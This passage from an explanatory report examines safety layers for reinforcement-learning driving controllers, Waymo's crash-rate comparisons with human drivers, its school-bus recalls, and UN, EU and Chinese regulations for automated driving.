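Yan and colleagues trained every controller in medium traffic, with 24 other vehicles 10 to 20 m apart. They tested at six densities, from eight vehicles 20 to 30 m apart to 44 vehicles 5 to 10 m apart. A drive lasted at most 40 seconds. In a harder test, cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way in when the controlled car came close. The percentages of drives without a collision were:

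| Controller | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting | Two lanes, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.6 | 97.3 | 62.1 | 5.0 |
| Lagrangian | 96.9 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 37.9 |
| Action-checked | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 38.0 |
| Action-checked, revised rules | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 87.5 |
| Full method | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 |

As traffic became denser, the plain controller's safety fell the most, while the full method had almost no collisions at any of the six densities. The Lagrangian controller did well on the two-lane road but did worse than the plain one at merging and exiting, so a constraint in training doesn't ensure safe driving in every task.

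It is less clear how much the checks slowed the car, because Yan and colleagues plot average speeds by method but don't list them. They describe the plain controller as fast, but it crashed on more than nine drives in ten on the two-lane road. On a road with more lanes, the full method averaged 7.3 m/s, with a maximum of 10 m/s, among cars that started at 5 to 6 m/s. With forced lane changes, its average fell to 6.7 m/s and it still collided on 13.4 per cent of drives. All these speeds are far below real motorway speeds.

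The action-checked controller merged successfully on 87 per cent of drives, against 59 per cent for the plain one. It took its exit on 42 per cent of drives and the full method did so on 80 per cent, while the plain and Lagrangian controllers never did. The unchecked controllers did worse on both safety and progress, so checking actions did not trade progress for safety in these tasks.

### Do worst-case assumptions make cars timid?

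A safety layer that accounts for everything another driver could do may leave a car with few permitted actions. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect safety layer, which changes a command only if the command could take the car out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. The paper proves that a controller trained and used with this layer can earn as much reward in the long run as the best controller that never leaves that set. In its tests, a simulated car either drove to a goal among pillars or circled quickly inside a square wall. With a layer that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each command, the car had no safety violations in training and earned at least as much reward as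 controllers without a safety layer.

The proof compares the controller with the best *safe* one, so it rules out a further loss caused by the layer itself, but requiring safety can still reduce performance. Assumptions about other drivers determine what counts as safe. If any vehicle ahead might stop instantly, even the best safe controller has to leave a gap of 65 m at 20 m/s. The test was also easy in one respect, because the car could always make itself safe by stopping, which isn't true in a motorway lane.

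Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a useful rule cannot cover everything physically possible. They want regulators to set reasonable limits on what a driver must expect, with different values for wet or icy roads. This makes the trade-off public, but it means accepting that the car ahead will occasionally brake harder than the limit.

### When the assumptions are wrong

A safety layer can only check what the sensors detect. Designers can allow for small measurement errors by adding them to the safety margin. If the measured gap could be 2 m too long and the leader's measured speed 0.5 m/s too high, the 40 m gap in the earlier example has to grow by about 3 m. But if the sensors miss a vehicle, the layer won't stop the controller from driving into it.

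To guard against this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object in at least two independent ways. If each method misses a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours, both would miss the same one about once in a billion hours. This holds only if their failures are unrelated, but heavy rain or glare could affect both at once.

In the highway study, the action-checked controller collided often when the model of other drivers was wrong. It had no collisions until cars began to force their way in, and then it collided on 62 per cent of two-lane drives. Revising the rules, partly by treating a car near the lane line as being in both lanes, reduced this to 12.5 per cent. Better assumptions about other drivers mattered much more here than the choice between the action-checked and Lagrangian controllers.

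Krasowski and colleagues recommend checking the model against recorded behaviour and widening its limits until they cover what real drivers do. Wider limits make the car more cautious, which partly brings back the first objection. An imperfect layer can still be worth having. Oh and colleagues also tested one that relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either method they compared it with.

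### Leaning on the layer

A controller trained behind a safety layer may never learn to drive safely on its own. If the layer brakes whenever necessary, the controller can constantly command full throttle without penalty. Such a controller would be dangerous if the layer failed, and the ride could be uncomfortable even if the layer worked. Adding the layer only after training has a different problem, which Oh and colleagues call "chattering", where the controller keeps proposing unsafe actions and the layer keeps overriding them.

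The usual remedy is to train with the safety layer in place and penalize the controller when the layer intervenes. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), the penalty depends on the difference between the proposed command and the corrected one. Krasowski and colleagues found that a constant penalty was enough in their tests, producing the highest rewards and the fewest interventions whether the layer replaced commands or corrected them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that training with the same layer the robot will later use already teaches a controller to avoid unnecessary overrides, because the consequences of those overrides are part of its training.

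These methods reduce how often the safety layer intervenes, but they don't show that the controller would be safe without it. Developers can test this in simulation by switching the layer off and counting collisions.

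## What do crash records and regulations measure on public roads?

Commercial driverless cars combine several methods, and companies rarely disclose how much of the driving comes from reinforcement learning. A crash record also reflects the sensors, the maps, any hand-written rules and the people who assist the cars remotely, so road data can show how safe a whole system is, but not whether one reward or safety layer works better than another.

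The best data come from Waymo, because it publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver. US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Without mileage, outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### The insurance institute's comparison

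The main difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is deciding what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any contact at all, including a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the companies' reports and judging whether a reasonable person driving an ordinary car would have reported each incident to the police.

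The study started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. It excluded about a quarter of the incidents because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or nothing happened that it counted as a crash. It classified 159 of the remaining 736 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver.

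These cars had covered about 50 million miles. For comparison, the researchers used police records from the same urban areas, where people had driven 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways. The rates are crashes per million miles:

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60 to 75% lower |
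| With a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower | 68 to 89% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower | 63 to 98% lower |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The two rear-end rows include only crashes between two vehicles. The human rate is the same in both rows because each such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind in 13 of Waymo's 15 rear-end crashes.

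Needless braking should make a car more likely to be hit from behind, but the study found no sign that Waymo's cars are hit this way more often than human drivers. Their estimated rate is 40 per cent lower, although the uncertainty range just includes no difference. The cars may still brake needlessly at times, but not often enough to make their rate clearly higher than that of human drivers.

The overall result is strong because other methods have produced similar figures and the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 per cent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 per cent of the others.

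Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is partly due to empty cars. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19 per cent went beyond property damage or had an unknown outcome, compared with 45 per cent of those with occupied cars. If the percentage had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74 per cent instead of 81.

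The study includes no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is only weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate. At the human rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about one time in three.

Teoh and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other companies or to new cities. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human drivers' rate, but this was based on two crashes. The human figures also covered larger areas than Waymo's. The San Francisco figures, for example, include Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not then operate.

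### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with its estimate for human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82 per cent fewer with any injury, and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed.

The first figure is based on about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent. The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time.

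Waymo's injury rate for human drivers includes an adjustment for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. These choices matter a great deal in San Francisco. The table compares injury crashes per million miles, though the two sources cover different years:

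| City | Human rate, IIHS | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo's figure without the 32 per cent adjustment | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference between the two human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is still 3.6 times the IIHS rate without the adjustment, probably because IIHS included quieter suburbs. Waymo's 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on the choice of roads. Even against the lower IIHS rate, its cars had about 47 per cent fewer injury crashes, and this comparison disadvantages Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that may not have been reported to the police.

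Results also depend on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo cites national figures for 2022, when 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash per 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a robotaxi fleet, because the fleet's crash count includes every crash involving one of its cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give a figure of 829,000 km (515,000 miles) per crash for American drivers. This is close to the first figure, so it probably overstates human drivers' safety relative to individual simulated cars.

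### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Critics say the average human driver is too low a standard, as in the Streetsblog USA headline *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't make a system "safe", but argue that both comparisons are legitimate.

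The average human driver's crash rate is the right standard for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but it is less useful for deciding whether a company has done enough to prevent them. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but only in collision-avoidance tests. It says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive.

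Quartz (2026) also reports a concern that Waymo's data cover only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparisons with human drivers also exclude freeways, so they provide no evidence about driving at the speeds where following distance matters most.

### More assertive driving

Waymo's early cars had a reputation for hesitating. In late 2025, Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars more assertive, and that this had been necessary to expand in San Francisco. If assertive driving were much less safe, the crash rate should have risen.

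According to Waymo's published totals, its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in their first 71.1 million miles, which they had driven by about spring 2025. By June 2026, the total was about 80 in 271.3 million miles. The later 200 million miles therefore included about 46 of these crashes, or roughly 0.23 per million miles, down from 0.48. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and a change in the mix of cities is unlikely to explain it, since the overall rates in the five cities range only from 0.23 to 0.32.

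Waymo improved its software in other ways over the same period, so this doesn't show that assertive driving is safer. But if the new style caused extra crashes, the other improvements prevented more crashes than it added.

Front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, but only 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has cut injury crashes at intersections by 96 per cent, but front-to-rear ones by only 48 per cent. A car has much less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

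### School buses

In 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, since children may be crossing. But Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses, and this aim overrode the aim of stopping.

Software dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo explained this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars. The company knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions.

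In October 2025, when NHTSA opened its first investigation, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, 12 citations in seven weeks amount to roughly one every 1.2 million miles. IIHS found one police-reportable crash every 780,000 miles. The crash rate did not include this fairly frequent and potentially deadly mistake.

Waymo changed its software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way. All the cars had the new software by 17 November. Austin's school district still documented 19 incidents over the school year and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times.

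At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

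On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it.

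NHTSA is separately investigating a crash on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

In two other recalls, Waymo lowered risk by offering passengers less service while it developed permanent fixes. NHTSA describes the first defect as software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a fast road, and Waymo responded by tightening its weather restrictions. In the second recall, NHTSA describes cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, and Waymo responded by restricting freeway driving.

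### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla leaves part of the trade-off to the driver by offering speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, in its FSD (Supervised) software. When Tesla introduced Mad Max in October 2025, its release notes described higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than in Hurry, the next fastest profile. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile. The regulator had also opened an investigation that month into reports that the software ran red lights and broke other traffic laws.

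The profiles have a similar purpose to the adjustable weights in Gigaflow, although Tesla has not explained how they work internally. A faster profile probably saves little time for the emergency stopping distance it adds. Driving ten miles at 80 mph instead of 70 saves about one minute but lengthens the braking distance by 31 per cent.

Crash rates for each profile would not show how much risk the faster ones add, because drivers who choose Mad Max may also supervise the car differently or use it on different roads. A fair test would assign profiles at random on the same routes.

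### A following distance written into law

UN Regulation No. 157 is the clearest example of a rule that sets numbers for a driving controller. It covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, where the system drives and the person must be ready to take over. The first version applied up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At lower speeds, the system has to keep at least these distances from the vehicle ahead:

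| Speed | Minimum time gap | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m |

The car-following reward that Zhu and colleagues published in 2019 would fail this test because it is highest at 1.26 seconds, which is only 21 m at 60 km/h. The rule also indirectly limits traffic flow. If every car is 4.5 m long and travels at 60 km/h with the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,920 vehicles an hour.

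For vehicles that cut in, the regulation specifies when the system must be able to avoid a collision. If the other vehicle is slower and holds its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system has to avoid it whenever

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{c}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $c$ is the closing speed in m/s and time to collision (TTC) is measured as the vehicle enters the lane. The first term is the TTC at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent contact, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before braking. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h. The limit is then 0.81 seconds, so the system must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 4.5 m.

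The law effectively requires that the car be able to brake much harder than passengers find comfortable, so a controller with a fixed comfort limit of 3 m/s² could not comply.

The regulation also describes the human driver that a system should match. In its guidance on cut-ins, a competent and careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². Engineers can simulate this driver and check which collisions it would have avoided.

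### The newer rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. A system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

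This time the comparison is a general concept rather than a model with reaction times. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, explains that manufacturers should describe how they determine and apply the concept, and it doesn't presume that any method is better than another. For example, a manufacturer could simulate a careful driver or compare crash rates.

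Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure that every system must reach. Manufacturers instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. They also need an audited safety management system, and must monitor their cars after launch and report what happens. If a car has a collision during approval testing, guidance proposed by the engineering body SAE would require the manufacturer to find the root cause and show how it had dealt with any part the system played.

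A flexible standard can cover both a robotaxi in a city and a lorry on a motorway, which no table of following distances could do. But two authorities could judge the same evidence differently, and outsiders have no number to check.

According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the framework does not allow a system to rely on learning that modifies it in real time. Developers can still use reinforcement learning to train a controller before release.

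UN Regulation No. 185 will not bind countries that notify the UN that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation applies in a country only once that country puts it into its own law.

China has its own mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, which was published in July 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. It requires performance at the level of a competent, attentive human driver. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described the planned national rules as based on the UN draft but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

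The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking. A footnote in the rules gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport services.

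The United States relies mainly on crash reports and recalls. Its representative at the January meeting said the government intended to publish the UN draft for public comment. Teoh and colleagues recommend that US regulators also require companies to report mileage by month and location, and say whether a person was supervising. Without this information, regulators cannot tell from crash counts whether a company's cars are becoming safer.

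### Do any rules limit comfort, traffic flow or fuel use?

A few rules limit acceleration and jerk, but only for particular systems and manoeuvres. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, caps the sideways acceleration that a lane-keeping assistance system may produce at 3 m/s², and sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, at 5 m/s³. Gigaflow's comfort limits use the same two numbers.

Regulation No. 157 limits how hard the system should brake in two situations, which protects following traffic as well as passengers. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore the minimum distance without harsh braking, unless there is an emergency. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the system should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² as it stops the car.

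The new UN rules prohibit unreasonable disruption to traffic flow but set no minimum speed or maximum delay. The British government proposed guidance to clarify what this means, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Under this guidance, a driverless car may join a motorway from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if others have to adjust their speed. The guidance doesn't specify how long a car may wait before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

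None of these UN driving rules limits fuel use. Governments regulate fuel economy and emissions separately, mostly with laboratory tests in which the car follows a prescribed speed profile. These tests don't measure the fuel a controller would save by braking less, because the profile fixes when the car brakes.
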